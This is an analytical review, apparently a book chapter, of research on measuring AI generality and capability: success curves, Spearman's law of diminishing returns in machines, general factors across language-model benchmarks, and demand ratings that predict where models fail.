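An agent that fails every game is perfectly regular, and it becomes less regular as soon as it starts to win some. The strong negative correlations between performance and regularity, which make the best systems look like specialists, may therefore show little more than that better systems won some games. When the calculation includes difficulty, the relationship almost disappears. Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo took this as reassurance that progress on the two benchmarks had not significantly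 reduced generality.

Individual systems also show the difference between generality and regularity. AIJim, a competition entry that randomly samples possible sequences of moves, had high generality and low regularity. NovTea, which uses a planning method specially adjusted for the competition, had high regularity but fairly low generality. One would expect these results from the systems' designs, but two examples are only weak evidence that the measure is valid.

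The way the researchers selected the games weakens this reassurance. Before drawing the curves, they removed four of the 41 usable Atari games and six of the 154 usable levels from the competition because weaker systems tended to do better on them than stronger ones. One of the four Atari games was *Tennis*, where a system can avoid heavy losses by never serving. Some of the removed games may simply be bad test items, as *Tennis* probably is. In others, capable systems may neglect something that simple ones can do, and removing those games makes the capable systems look more general. Repeating the analysis with the removed games included would be a useful check.

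### Chess programs and flower classifiers

The chess results come from two World Computer Chess Championships, where each opponent's difficulty is its final score. In Reykjavik in 2005, the program Zappa won every game except a draw with Fute, which lost all its other games. In Leiden in 2015, no low-ranked program beat a high-ranked one, and draws usually occurred between programs with similar scores.

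The draw between Zappa and Fute shows how much one result can affect γ at the extremes of performance. If Zappa's 11 opponents were evenly spaced on a scale ending at the strongest, its capability would be 10.5 out of a possible 11, but its γ would be −0.95 because it dropped its only half-point against the easiest opponent. Fute would also get −0.95, because it scored its only half-point against the hardest. The actual calculation must have used a different spacing or a longer scale, since two values that low would keep the average of the 12 programs below the published 0.73. When an agent succeeds or fails almost everywhere, spread and capability are safer to report because γ depends on a few results.

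Hernández-Orallo and colleagues write that the orderly results in Leiden led to a higher average generality than in Reykjavik, but their summary table shows the reverse, with a γ of 0.41 for Leiden and 0.73 for Reykjavik. The text may refer to Γ, which can rank groups differently from γ. A copying error is also possible, because the Leiden row has the same two values as the row for letter series, 0.41 for γ and 0.32 for its correlation with capability. The Leiden figure is too uncertain to use as evidence.

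For the iris flowers, the researchers started with 473 classifiers from OpenML, a public collection of machine-learning results, and kept the 419 that classified at least 35 per cent of the flowers correctly. None of these had a negative γ when difficulty was measured as the share of similar flowers that belonged to other species. The cut-off partly explains this result. Guessing among three species gives 33 per cent accuracy, so the discarded classifiers were the ones most likely to show no relation to difficulty.

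On that scale, the most general classifier was a decision tree that applies a simple probability rule at the end of each branch. It had a spread of 0.113 and a capability of 0.525, while the most capable classifier, the neural network, had a spread of 0.194 and a capability of 0.797. When the researchers measured difficulty by the number of conditions in a decision tree, the classifiers scored closer together. The most general was then a support vector machine, which separates groups by drawing boundaries between them, and it was almost as capable as the most capable classifier (4.65 against 4.80). Most irises closely resemble others of their species, so a few borderline flowers determine much of the curve, and these rankings might not hold on other data.

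### Why the averages do not form a league table

The table gives the mean γ for each test in the 2021 summary, which does not include the reinforcement-learning exercises with Good and Evil.

| Test | Who took it | Source of difficulty | Mean γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elithorn's mazes | 496 people | Features of the maze | 0.31 |
| Letter series | 48 people, 12 programs | Levin's Kt | 0.41 |
| Distorted pictures | People, macaques, six networks | Image distortion | 0.54 |
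| Odour span task | 10 rats | Number of smells | 0.28 |
| Iris flowers | 419 classifiers | Similar flowers from other species | 0.75 |
| Iris flowers | 419 classifiers | Conditions in a decision tree | 0.84 |
| Chess, Reykjavik | 12 programs | Opponent's score | 0.73 |
| Chess, Leiden | 9 programs | Opponent's score | 0.41 (doubtful) |
| Atari games | 23 AI systems, human reference | Comparison with the human | 0.88 |
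| Atari games | 23 AI systems, human reference | Ranks | 0.83 |
| Competition games | 23 AI systems | Ranks | 0.78 |
| Physical tasks | 53 orangutans | Ranks | 0.74 |
| Primate test battery | Children, chimpanzees, orangutans | Reference distribution | 0.91 |

Hernández-Orallo and colleagues interpret the mean γ as an indication of how much of a group's behaviour the difficulty scale explains. The 0.31 for the mazes may therefore partly reflect a scale that is a poor guide to what people find hard. Ranking the groups' generality by mean γ would lead to the absurd conclusions that flower classifiers are far more general than people, and that people solving mazes are barely more general than rats sniffing pots of scent.

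In the table, changing only the definition of difficulty raises the generality value of the iris classifiers by 0.09 and lowers that of the Atari systems by 0.05. When difficulty is based on other agents' results, every value except the doubtful Leiden figure is 0.73 or higher, in line with the level those methods tend to produce by construction. Values range from 0.28 to 0.84 when difficulty is based on the items themselves.

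An average also depends on which agents it includes. Adding ten more programs that always answer x would lower the mean for letter series, even though the results of the people who took the test would stay the same. Comparing kinds of agent requires separate values for each kind, on the same items with the same difficulties.

### Are humans more general?

Hernández-Orallo and colleagues conclude from all these experiments that "humans tend to be more general than other groups", meaning other animals and the AI systems of the time. Only five of the tests included both humans and another group, and two of those cannot support the claim. On the Atari games, success meant doing at least as well as the human reference, so the human passed every game by definition. On the primate battery, the published average combines the children's results with those of the apes.

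In the other three comparisons, people were more general than most of the programs on letter series and than macaques and six neural networks at recognising distorted pictures, but less general than Q-learning in the exercises with Good and Evil. The letter-series result is the most secure because it uses individual curves and a difficulty scale that doesn't depend on human performance, but the programs were weak. The picture result may depend on the narrow range of difficulty. The Q-learning result compares a pooled group of people with a specially tuned algorithm.

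The picture test is the only direct evidence comparing humans with other animals, and it involves five monkeys. The low values for rats cannot be compared with human values because no human did the odour task, and people might also have values near the constant case if they had to remember dozens of smells. The data therefore support the narrower claim that people were more general than some simple programs at one kind of reasoning and probably more general than the networks of 2018 at one kind of recognition.

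Most of these tests also leave out the best reason for thinking that humans are general, which is that the same person could attempt the mazes, the letter series, the pictures, the video games and a game of chess. Repdiff can attempt only letter series, and a chess program only chess. Capturing this difference would require putting all the tasks on one difficulty scale and counting a program as failing the easy tasks it cannot attempt, which none of the eleven comparisons did.

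## Testing whether generality falls as capability rises

The 2021 paper separates capability from generality, but the two could still be linked. Psychologists have debated for a century whether people's abilities correlate less strongly with each other among more able people. If something similar is true of machines, AI systems may become more specialised as they improve.

### Spearman's law of diminishing returns

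Charles Spearman divided people who had taken a set of mental tests into a low-ability group and a normal group. The mean correlation between tests was 0.78 in the low-ability group and 0.47 in the normal group, as Hernández-Orallo (2019) recounts in *AI Generality and Spearman's Law of Diminishing Returns*. The general factor, g, therefore explained more of the variation in test scores among less able people. Later studies replicated the result, which became known as Spearman's law of diminishing returns.

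Spearman compared this pattern to diminishing returns in economics, where adding more of one input eventually brings smaller gains. Someone with plenty of general mental energy would likewise gain little from having more. He also suggested that hard problems require many separate skills, which leaves general ability less to explain. Detterman and Daniel (1989) proposed instead that a weakness in central mental processes holds back everything that depends on them, so all of a person's scores are similarly low. In people without that weakness, scores can vary more from one task to another.

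One objection is that both groups usually take the same tests. If able people find the items easy, they can answer without much thought and hardly use their general ability. Fogarty and Stankov (1995) gave harder items to the abler group and easier items to the less able group. The effect vanished, and the abler group had the higher correlations. Such an experiment has to avoid items that are hard only because they need special knowledge. A number series based on the Fibonacci sequence, for example, mainly tests whether someone has seen that sequence before.

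Arthur Jensen raised a statistical objection: the abler groups in these studies usually varied less in ability. A simple model shows how much this could matter. Suppose each person's score on a test is their general level plus a deviation specific to that test. If v is the variance of the general level between people and s is the variance of the deviations, the correlation between any two tests is

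r = v / (v + s)

A correlation of 0.78 requires v to be 3.5 times s, and a correlation of 0.47 requires v to be 0.89 times s. If the deviations are equally large in both groups, Spearman's result requires only that the standard deviation of the general level be twice as large in the low-ability group as in the high-ability group. Murray and colleagues (2013) concluded that the law could be a statistical artefact.

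### Looking for the law in machines

In the 2019 study, Hernández-Orallo looked for the law in the 2015 video-game competition described in the last section. He treated every level of every game as a separate task, which gave 245 tasks, and scored each of the 23 programs by its share of wins. Of the 29,890 pairs of tasks, 58 per cent had a positive correlation, but the mean correlation was only 0.106.

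He then ranked the programs from lowest to highest average score and calculated the mean correlation within overlapping groups of 20, starting with the 20 weakest, then those ranked 2 to 21, and so on up to the 20 strongest. He repeated this with groups of 17, 14, 11, 8 and 5. Under Spearman's law, the correlation should fall as the groups get stronger.

Hernández-Orallo saw no clear trend. For groups of 14 and 11, the published slopes are negative and their 95 per cent confidence intervals exclude zero. Those intervals are probably too narrow, because neighbouring groups share all but one of their members and are hardly separate observations.

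Next, he gave the stronger groups harder tasks, as Fogarty and Stankov had done. He first measured difficulty by the level number within each game, but this had almost no relation to how often the programs won. He then used the share of attempts lost across all the programs. On this scale, the correlation rose significantly with ability for groups of 20 and 11, but not for groups of other sizes. The reverse of Jensen's objection makes even that rise doubtful, because the stronger groups also varied more in average score, which can itself raise the correlation.

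The second half of the study used tiny artificial worlds called cellular automata. Each world is a ring of 21 cells, each containing 0 or 1. At every step, a rule updates each cell based on its own value and those of its two neighbours. Three cells can form eight patterns, and a rule assigns 0 or 1 to each pattern, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules. Hernández-Orallo used all of them as tasks, so no one chose which tasks to include from this family.

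An agent occupies one cell, sees the two cells beside it, and can move and change a cell's content. It earns more reward when there are more 1s around it, especially close by. The agents were 400 randomly generated programs of up to 20 instructions. The mean correlation between tasks was 0.125, and it fell slightly as ability rose. But a simple trick could explain the positive correlations, because an agent that keeps writing 1s does well under most rules.

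To defeat this trick, Hernández-Orallo reversed the reward for half of the tasks, so that 0s became desirable, and let the agents see whether their last reward had been high. The mean correlation among 256 such agents was 0.004. For the test with matched difficulty, he measured a task's difficulty by the length of the shortest program, out of 400 random ones, that reached the level of the top tenth.

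The table shows how much the fitted lines rise or fall from the bottom to the top of the ability ranking. Each range covers the results for the different group sizes.

| Setting | Mean correlation | Variance explained by one factor | Change, same tasks for all | Change, harder tasks for abler agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video games, 23 programs | 0.106 | 22% | −0.04 to +0.07 | −0.02 to +0.15 |
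| Automata, 400 agents | 0.125 | 16% | −0.04 to 0 | Not tested |
| Automata with reversed rewards, 256 agents | 0.004 | 1% | About 0 | About +0.01 |

The slight fall in the first automata experiment closely followed the variance in the agents' average scores. Much of this match is arithmetic, because when every task's scores are standardised, the variance of the agents' averages nearly equals the mean correlation (0.128 against 0.125 here). Selecting agents with similar averages removes most of that variance, so the correlations shrink too. They shrink most in the middle of the ranking, where the agents are most alike and where Hernández-Orallo found the lowest values.

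He concluded that the law did not appear in either setting. He called the opposite hypothesis, that correlations grow stronger among more capable agents facing suitably hard tasks, the "universal law of augmenting returns". He finds it more plausible for machines because there is no obvious limit to how hard their tasks can become. But the increases he found were tiny, often not significant, and came from only two settings. The agents were also weak, and the general factor in their results was so small that diminishing returns would be hard to detect.

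### From groups to individual agents

These tests all compare groups. One can use the 2021 measures to study a different question, whether more capable individuals are less general.

In the model of test scores, if levels are in units of difficulty and there are many tests, a person's general level is their capability, Ψ, and the standard deviation of their deviations, √s, is their spread. Spearman's two correlations could then mean that normal people are as general as less able people, but their capabilities vary half as much. They could equally mean that capabilities vary by the same amount in both groups, but normal people have twice the spread and so half the generality, Γ. The correlations cannot distinguish these cases, but each person's own success curve could.

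Hernández-Orallo and colleagues calculated the correlation between capability and normalised generality, γ, in 13 analyses of the 2021 data. The correlations range from −0.32 to 0.92, with a median of 0.11, and ten are positive. If more capable agents were less general, most of these correlations should be negative.

Neither extreme is good evidence. The −0.32 comes from the iris classifiers, and it becomes 0.11 when the measure of difficulty is based on a decision tree instead. The 0.92 comes from the picture test, which had only eight groups or networks to compare and the narrow range of difficulty discussed earlier.

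The human results are more useful. Among the 496 people who solved mazes, the correlation between capability and generality was 0.03, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about −0.06 to 0.12, so any decline in generality must be slight. Among the 48 people who did the letter series, it was 0.36, with an interval of 0.08 to 0.58, which excludes zero. Among the ten rats, it was 0.16, but the interval is wide, from −0.52 to 0.72, because there were so few animals.

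Another problem with using γ for this test is that, among agents with identical spread, the version without the root rises with capability up to the middle of the scale and then falls. With a spread of 2 on a scale from 0 to 10, γ is 0.81 at a capability of 3, 0.84 at 5, and 0.81 at 7. A group in the lower half of the scale could therefore show a positive correlation between capability and γ even if its more capable members had no less spread than the others. Comparing capability with spread directly would avoid this.

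Hernández-Orallo and colleagues say that the data do not support Spearman's law when "expressed with the new capability and generality metrics". That qualification matters because most of the tests involved one kind of task, whereas Spearman's claim is about correlations between different mental tests. The 2021 results are evidence against a general tendency for capable agents to be specialists, but they have little bearing on his original observation about groups of people.

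### Why limited resources might favour generality

Hernández-Orallo and colleagues argue that pressure to save resources may favour generality, because an agent at any level of capability gets the most successes for its resources by covering the easy tasks first.

Suppose an agent has 10 units of resources and can choose among six tasks, which take 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6 units to learn. The tasks occur equally often and bring equal rewards. The best plan is to learn the four tasks that need the fewest units, which uses up exactly 10. Replacing a task in the plan with an unlearned one that needs fewer units frees resources without losing any reward, so the agent does best by learning every task up to some resource requirement and none beyond it. If difficulty reflects the resources needed to learn a task, such an agent is perfectly general.

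Changing the rewards can reverse the result. If the agent learns the hardest task, it has four units left, enough for two others, such as the two easiest. This earns more than learning the four easiest if the hardest task is worth more than twice as much as each of the others. The agent then fails the tasks that need 3, 4 and 5 units. With one unit of difficulty per task, its capability is 3 and its spread is 2.4, compared with 4 and zero for the generalist. The same happens if all rewards are equal but the hardest task comes up more than twice as often as each of the others.

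How easily this happens depends on how quickly the required search grows with difficulty. On a scale like Levin's Kt, where each unit of difficulty doubles the search, a task five units harder takes 32 times as much, so it must be 32 times as valuable to give the same reward for each unit of search. If one of the six tasks is valuable but the agent can't tell which, all six have the same expected reward, and the four easiest are again the best choice.

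The example also assumes that learning one task does not make another easier to learn. Suppose instead that each subject takes 5 units to enter and each task in it takes 1 more. With 10 units, an agent that stays in one subject can learn five tasks, while an agent that enters two subjects has no units left to learn any. Specialising is now best, even though all the tasks are equally common and rewarding. Skills that help in many subjects, such as reading, favour generality instead.

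Hernández-Orallo and colleagues acknowledge that real tasks are neither equally likely nor equally rewarded, and they claim their proof only for equally likely problems. So the argument shows how generality can benefit an agent, but whether it does depends on the environment. The argument gives no reason to expect more capable agents to be less general. With 21 units, the agent in the first example could learn all six tasks, whatever their rewards.

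### The common factor in language models

Language models provide much larger samples than the 23 game-playing programs, and several research groups have looked for a general factor in them. In these studies, models take the place of people, and benchmarks (standard sets of questions or tasks) take the place of mental tests. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) describes this analogy as mathematical rather than cognitive.

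Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, removed near-duplicates from a set of 3,862 models, leaving 591. The mean correlation between 12 tests was 0.73, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 in humans, and one general factor explained 66 per cent of the variance. Part of the gap may come from the tests, because many had hundreds of items, which makes scores more reliable, and none covered spatial ability. Among the six shortest tests, the mean correlation was 0.63. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), one factor explained 75 per cent of the variance between 156 models on ten benchmarks.

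Ilić and Gignac discuss a proposal to define artificial general intelligence by such positive correlations instead of by human-level performance. By that definition, even a set of very weak models could have general intelligence if the better ones were better at everything. Ilić and Gignac chose the more cautious term "artificial general ability" because the models may be showing acquired expertise rather than intelligence.

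A common factor may also largely reflect the size of the models. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2026) analysed 4,395 models on 19 tasks. The mean correlation was 0.64, and it fell to 0.48 after he removed the part of each score that the model's size predicted. Kearns argues that the dominant factor in earlier studies is a stand-in for size. Size doesn't explain all of the correlation, but other things that developers improve together, such as the training data, could account for some of what remains.

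Another difficulty is that the models are not independent. In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) examined more than 4,000 entries on a public leaderboard and found support for a general factor alongside separate factors for each benchmark. They warn that many entries are modified, merged or compressed versions of a few base models. Treating these entries as independent makes the results look more precise than they are and biases the factors towards the model families with the most entries.

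*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) comes closest to testing diminishing returns in language models. It compares seven models released between March 2023 and March 2024 with seven from the following six months, using five benchmarks. The average score rose from 59 to 80 per cent, while the share of variance explained by a single component fell from 92 to 77 per cent. A further fall to 64 per cent, on four benchmarks, is based on only four models.

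Krakauer attributes the decline to developers pursuing different designs and specialities. But Jensen's objection applies here too. If all pairs of benchmarks are equally correlated, the two shares correspond to correlations of about 0.90 and 0.71. In the model used for Spearman's groups, this drop would occur if the standard deviation of general level were about half as large among the later models as among the earlier ones, without any model becoming more uneven. Scores that average 80 per cent also leave the best models less room to score above the rest.

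He also removed the common component from 19 models' scores on five benchmarks and found that the remainders for different benchmarks were mostly negatively correlated, with an average of −0.24. The average would be about −0.25 whatever the models were like, because the benchmarks contribute almost equally to the common component, so each model's remainders must add up to roughly zero. The negative average therefore doesn't support his interpretation that models trade off abilities, such as knowledge against coding. The pattern within the remainders is more informative. Models with higher remainders in competition mathematics tended to have higher remainders on advanced science questions, and the same was true of school arithmetic and coding.

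If benchmark scores share a strong common factor, a model's rank on some of the benchmarks roughly predicts its rank on the others, as long as the model resembles those in the sample. But this prediction is only weak evidence of how general the model is. If every model in a collection fails even the easiest questions about maps, their map scores are all zero, and the analyst has to drop that test. The other benchmarks could still yield a perfect common factor, even though none of the models can answer questions about maps.

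## Measuring language models and predicting where they fail

When someone decides whether to give a task to an AI system, the shape of the system's success curve can matter more than the area under it. Suppose two assistants both have a capability of 5 on a scale from 0 to 10. The first assistant's success follows a normal curve with a spread of 0.5, so it completes 98 per cent of tasks of difficulty 4 and 2 per cent of tasks of difficulty 6. The second completes half the tasks at every difficulty. The user can give the first assistant everything up to difficulty 4 and keep the rest. Knowing how hard a task is doesn't help predict whether the second will succeed, so the user has to check every result or find out which kinds of task it can do. A perfectly general assistant would be even easier to rely on than the first, because task transitivity means that success on one task guarantees success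 on every easier task.

### Generality as a risk factor

In *Exploring AI Safety in Degrees*, Burden and Hernández-Orallo (2020) apply this idea to the dangers of AI. They treat capability, generality and control as separate quantities, each with its own effect on risk. Control is how deliberate and consistent an agent's behaviour is, so an agent that takes a different route to the same goal each time has little control.

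They define the three quantities for a simple grid world. The agent moves one cell at a time and has to reach a goal cell within a fixed number of steps. Some cells may be pits, which the agent can enter but never leave. The difficulty of a grid is one minus the chance that an agent moving at random reaches the goal in time. Capability is again the area under the success curve, while generality is a proxy for how steeply the curve falls. Control in one grid is

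c = Hₘₐₓ − H

H is the entropy of the cells the agent visits, which measures how unpredictable they are, and Hₘₐₓ is the largest possible entropy. The agent's overall control is the average of c over the grids where its chance of success is above a chosen threshold. Its risk is the chance of falling into a pit, averaged over all grids.

An agent that reaches only nearby goals is general but not very capable. An agent is a specialist if it reaches only goals in the upper half of the grid, perhaps because the goal was usually there during training.

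Burden and Hernández-Orallo expect the random walker to have medium generality and low capability. By their definition, though, it solves a fraction 1 − h of the grids of difficulty h. If the grids cover every difficulty from 0 to 1, its success rate falls in a straight line from 1 to 0, and its capability is half the maximum, which is not low. Measuring difficulty by how many times the walker's chance of success halves would fit their expectation better, because its capability would then be 1.4 on a scale with no upper limit.

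They also argue that more control means less risk, because an agent that rarely strays from a successful route will rarely enter a pit. This argument has a gap, because control covers only the grids where the agent usually succeeds, while risk covers all of them. An agent that always walks straight towards the goal and ignores pits has high control, but it falls into every pit on its path.

Burden and Hernández-Orallo see both risks and benefits in generality. A more general system can do more kinds of task, so it takes longer to establish that it is safe. If it is also highly capable, it may find unintended ways to gain control over its surroundings. But of two equally capable systems, the more general one fails more of the hardest tasks, which may be the most dangerous. Its failures are also easier to anticipate. They find it reassuring, for example, to know that an automated assistant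 works well on all easy tasks.

These effects can all be real because they concern different people. Predictable failures protect users who rely on the system, while the range of things the system can do matters more to anyone it might harm. The paper contains definitions and arguments but no experimental results, so it doesn't estimate how large these effects are.

Even a very steep curve predicts only whether a system will succeed, not how it will do so or what side effects it will cause. Nobody can foresee exactly how a system will solve a problem that they could not solve themselves.

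### Misunderstood instructions and errors on easy tasks

A language model can fail because it cannot do a task or because it has misunderstood what the user wants. *How General-Purpose Is a Language Model?* (Casares, Loe and colleagues, 2022) used difficulty to separate these causes in GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020. Thirty-six people each wrote prompts for 12 small jobs, and GPT-3 responded to the resulting 432 prompts. Another 34 people did the same jobs without the model.

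The four kinds of job were working out a discounted price, writing to a customer about an investment, suggesting a recipe for given ingredients and utensils, and writing a song for a two-year-old. Each had three levels of difficulty. Harder discounts needed more operations, for example, and harder songs had to include more animals.

If the model understands an instruction and has some ability, it should do well on the easiest version of a job and worse as the job gets harder. Errors on the easiest version therefore suggest misunderstanding, and any increase in errors on harder versions suggests limited ability. A member of the research team scored how far each answer fell short, from 0 for a fully satisfactory answer to 1 for a useless one. On the discount job, the average score was 0.71 even on the easiest version, and it rose with difficulty. The researchers concluded that GPT-3 often misunderstood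 the instruction. The other three jobs showed no clear trend, so the researchers could not use this method to separate the two causes there.

Even the result for discounts is ambiguous because, as Casares and colleagues acknowledge, a model with no ability would also fail the easiest version. Giving GPT-3 the same calculations as plain arithmetic would have helped resolve this. The people writing the prompts also caused some failures, since a third of their prompts for the customer email left out information the model needed.

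For any success curve, starting low is a different problem from starting high and falling early, and a user may be able to fix the first by rewording the request. This distinction still applies even though GPT-3 is long out of date, as is the finding that people were faster without it on every job except the song.

*Larger and More Instructable Language Models Become Less Reliable* (2024), by Lexin Zhou and other researchers, compared successive models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families. The models usually failed more often on questions that people found harder, so human difficulty helped predict where they would fail. But even the later models made errors at every level of difficulty, including the lowest, and people didn't reliably spot those errors at any level.

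The 2021 measure of generality is sensitive to such errors. An agent that solves 95 per cent of the items at every difficulty up to 10, and none beyond, has a capability of 9.5, close to the 10 of an agent that solves every item up to that difficulty and none beyond. But its spread is 2.2 instead of zero. A user who gives it only easy tasks will still get a wrong answer one time in twenty.

### Rating what each question demands

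A single difficulty value cannot explain why a model fails an item. A question may be hard because it requires advanced chemistry, a long calculation, or finding the relevant fact in three pages of text. The general-scales method of Zhou and colleagues therefore rates each item on 18 separate scales. The method first appeared as a preprint in March 2025 and then in *Nature* in April 2026.

Eleven of the scales cover abilities such as logical reasoning, verbal comprehension and working out what other people believe. Five cover areas of knowledge, from everyday life to the natural sciences. The last two are atypicality, or how unlikely the model is to have encountered the question before, and volume, which depends on how long a competent person would need to complete the task. A nineteenth rating, unguessability, measures how hard it is to guess the answer, and is 75 per cent for a question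 with four options.

Volume has its own scale because a question can be long without being demanding in any other way. A model that gets 95 per cent of simple additions right will complete a set of ten without error only about 60 per cent of the time. A test that marks the set as one item makes the model look weaker at arithmetic than it is.

The levels run from 0 for no demand to 5+ for very high demand, and each has a written description with three examples. To keep the scales comparable, Zhou and colleagues tie each level to how many people could answer. An item is at level *l* if a random sample of 10ˡ people has at least a 95 per cent chance of including someone who answers it correctly. They define the level as the highest number that meets this condition, but they must mean the lowest, because a larger sample is more likely to include such a person. On that reading, between 26 and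 95 per cent of people can answer an item at level 1, between 3 and 26 per cent at level 2, and fewer than 3 in 10,000 at level 5.

This is a rule of thumb, and Zhou and colleagues leave the proper calibration to future work. They also want ratios to be meaningful, so that level 6 is twice as demanding as level 3. The rule gives little support for that, because it implies that about a thousandth as many people can answer at level 6 as at level 3. An area under a curve needs only a fixed zero and even steps, and a tenfold drop per level is a reasonable basis for the steps.

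Rating 16,108 items on 18 scales takes 289,944 judgements, too many for people to make, so the researchers had OpenAI's GPT-4o make them. As a check, five of the researchers rated a sample of 50 items for each scale, with three people rating each item, and then met to settle their larger disagreements. GPT-4o's agreement with their final ratings averaged 0.86 on an index where anything above 0.7 usually counts as good. The researchers' agreement with one another before the meeting averaged 0.83.

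The table shows GPT-4o's ratings for one item, a question about a 58-year-old man.

| Level | Demands |
|---|---|
| 5 | Knowledge of applied sciences, which include medicine |
| 4 | Knowledge of natural sciences |
| 3 | Verbal comprehension, logical reasoning, atypicality |
| 2 | Attention, identifying relevant information, critical thinking, quantitative reasoning, knowledge of formal sciences, volume |
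| 1 | Verbal expression, knowing the limits of one's knowledge |
| 0 | Abstraction, understanding other minds, spatial reasoning, everyday knowledge, knowledge of social sciences |

The ratings suggest that a model is more likely to fail this question through lack of specialist knowledge than through weak arithmetic.

Ratings like these also show what a benchmark tests. Zhou and colleagues rated 20 benchmarks, mostly from papers published in 2024, and compared the ratings with what each benchmark's designers said it measured. A benchmark's questions should require a wide range of levels of the abilities it is meant to test and low levels of all others. None of the 20 met both conditions. For example, the questions in one benchmark of medical calculation differed mainly in how much attention it took to find the relevant details in the text, so a model that scores low on it may still be good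 at medical calculation.

### From success curves to an ability profile

With the ratings in place, the researchers ran 15 language models on all 16,108 items and drew 18 success curves for each model. The method keeps an item at level *l* of a scale if none of its other demands is above *l*. Ideally, the curve for logical reasoning would use only items that demand nothing else, but such items hardly exist.

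For example, Zhou and colleagues describe two questions that both have level 2 for identifying relevant information. The first, about a population, has no other demand above 2, so it counts towards that curve. The second, about a person called Baron Todd, reaches level 3 for attention, everyday knowledge and atypicality. The method leaves it out because a model could fail it due to one of those other demands.

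The researchers then fit a smooth falling curve to the average success at each level and define the model's ability as the area under it. This is the same quantity as capability in the 2021 paper, calculated 18 times. For Llama-3.1-405B, a model from Meta, the natural sciences curve is based on 3,785 items. The model answered 62 per cent of them correctly and had an ability of 4.3. Adding 500 copies of every level 5 item would lower its overall average to below 40 per cent but leave its ability unchanged.

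Zhou and colleagues interpret an ability of 4 as a 50 per cent chance of success on items of level 4. This works only for curves that start near 100 per cent, because ability is measured as the area under the curve. If success falls to half at level 3 and the curve is steep there, the area is also about 3. If the curve is so flat that it starts at 71 per cent, the area is 4.1, because the model still often succeeds well beyond level 3. The area and the level at which success is 50 per cent are therefore most likely to differ for weak models, whose curves often start low, and for knowledge of social sciences, which had the flattest curves.

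A flat curve also means low generality within that scale. For instance, a model may know a lot of history and little psychology. But a flaw in the scale could also be the cause, as with the rats that had to remember smells.

The curves are least reliable at the easiest and hardest levels. The natural-science curve for Llama-3.1-405B has no data at level 1, so its easy end comes entirely from the fit, and failures there would be the clearest sign of a specialist. The fitted curve can only fall as difficulty rises, so it also would not show if a model did better on harder items. At level 5, the hardest in the test, the best models still succeeded fairly often, and some of their abilities were estimated to be above 5. Those estimates depend on the shape of the fitted curve and on the researchers' assumption that success reaches zero by level 20.

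Zhou and colleagues propose extending the range with a second set of descriptions that would divide the items now at 5+ into levels from 5 to 10+. A co-author, writing in *Recent progress on the science of evaluations*, is more excited about scales for propensities, which describe what a system tends to do rather than what it can do.

### Reading one model's profile

DeepSeek-R1-Distilled-Qwen-14B is a fairly small model that learned to reason from the outputs of a much larger one. Its abilities were 4.5 for quantitative reasoning, 4.3 for logical reasoning and 4.2 for abstraction. The table compares its results on four benchmarks that are all supposed to test reasoning.

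| Benchmark | What its questions demand | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school arithmetic) | Typically 2 for quantitative reasoning, 1 for logical reasoning, 0 for abstraction | 90.5% |
| OlymMATH Easy (competition mathematics) | Less reasoning than OlymMATH Hard, but otherwise similar | 61.8% |
| GPQA (advanced science) | Less reasoning than OlymMATH Easy, but much more knowledge of natural and applied sciences | 59.1% |
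| OlymMATH Hard (competition mathematics) | Around 4 for reasoning, and sometimes 5 | 13.3% |

The profile explains the model's high score on GSM8K, where every reasoning demand is at least two levels below its ability. Based on the profile, Zhou and colleagues expect that reducing the model's quantitative ability to 3 would hardly affect its GSM8K results, while reducing it to 1 would affect them greatly. The model scores low on GPQA because it often lacks the knowledge, though it can handle the reasoning.

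The 13.3 per cent on OlymMATH Hard is lower than one might expect from abilities slightly above 4. One likely reason is that several demands are close to the model's limit at once. If a question has three such demands, and the model meets each half the time, independently of the others, it will meet all three on one question in eight.

Across the 15 models, knowledge depended mostly on size. Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, were better at mathematics, logic, identifying relevant information and understanding other minds. The result for understanding other minds is less certain because only about 300 items tested this ability. In both the Llama and DeepSeek families, the largest model was only slightly more able than the second largest. All 15 models date from early 2025 or before, so their profiles illustrate the method but are not a guide to current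 systems.

### How well the ratings predict success

The most practical test of the method is whether it can predict success on items a model has not yet tried. For each language model, Zhou and colleagues trained a random forest, which combines many decision trees, to estimate the chance of success from an item's 19 ratings. They compared it with two methods that use the question's text. One averages numerical representations of the words, and the other is a small language model trained to predict whether the larger one will succeed.

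They used AUROC, a standard statistic, to measure how well each method separates successes from failures. It is the chance that the method gives a higher probability to a randomly chosen success than to a randomly chosen failure. Guessing gives 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

If difficulty is the only predictor and no two items are equally difficult, AUROC equals one minus the share of misordered pairs. This is the measure of generality suggested earlier for difficulties that are only a ranking. It is 1 for a perfectly general agent and 0.75 for the earlier example of an agent with special knowledge, which had 16 misordered pairs out of a possible 64. The more specialised an agent is, the more a user needs to know about a task besides its difficulty to predict whether the agent will succeed.

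The table gives the average AUROC over the 15 models, with more weight on the more accurate ones. The figures in brackets are the typical gap between predicted and actual success rates, in percentage points.

| Items to predict | 19 ratings | Small language model | Average of words |
|---|---|---|---|
| New items from familiar tasks | 0.84 (1.1) | 0.84 (4.3) | 0.81 (3.2) |
| Tasks absent from the training data | 0.81 (2.2) | 0.79 (7.5) | 0.74 (4.7) |
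| Benchmarks absent from the training data | 0.75 (3.7) | 0.69 (12.1) | 0.48 (11.4) |

On familiar tasks, predictions from the ratings separate successes from failures no better than the small language model's do, but their probabilities are more accurate. The ratings' advantage grows on new tasks or benchmarks, which is the usual situation for someone about to use a model on their own work. Average accuracy, which developers normally publish, would give every item the same prediction and so an AUROC of 0.5.

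Prediction got worse mainly for the reasoning models. AUROC fell from 0.88 on familiar tasks to 0.83 on new benchmarks for GPT-4o, and from 0.85 to 0.71 for OpenAI's o1. Zhou and colleagues think one reason is that the collection has too few very hard items to show where the strongest models fail. If so, a test that is too easy makes it harder to predict a model's failures as well as to measure its capability.

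Some of the random forest's predictive success comes from features of the questions that have little to do with reasoning or knowledge. It reached 0.74 on familiar tasks and 0.64 on new benchmarks using only the ratings for atypicality, volume and unguessability. Without those three ratings, it reached 0.83 and 0.73, so they add little to the other ratings.

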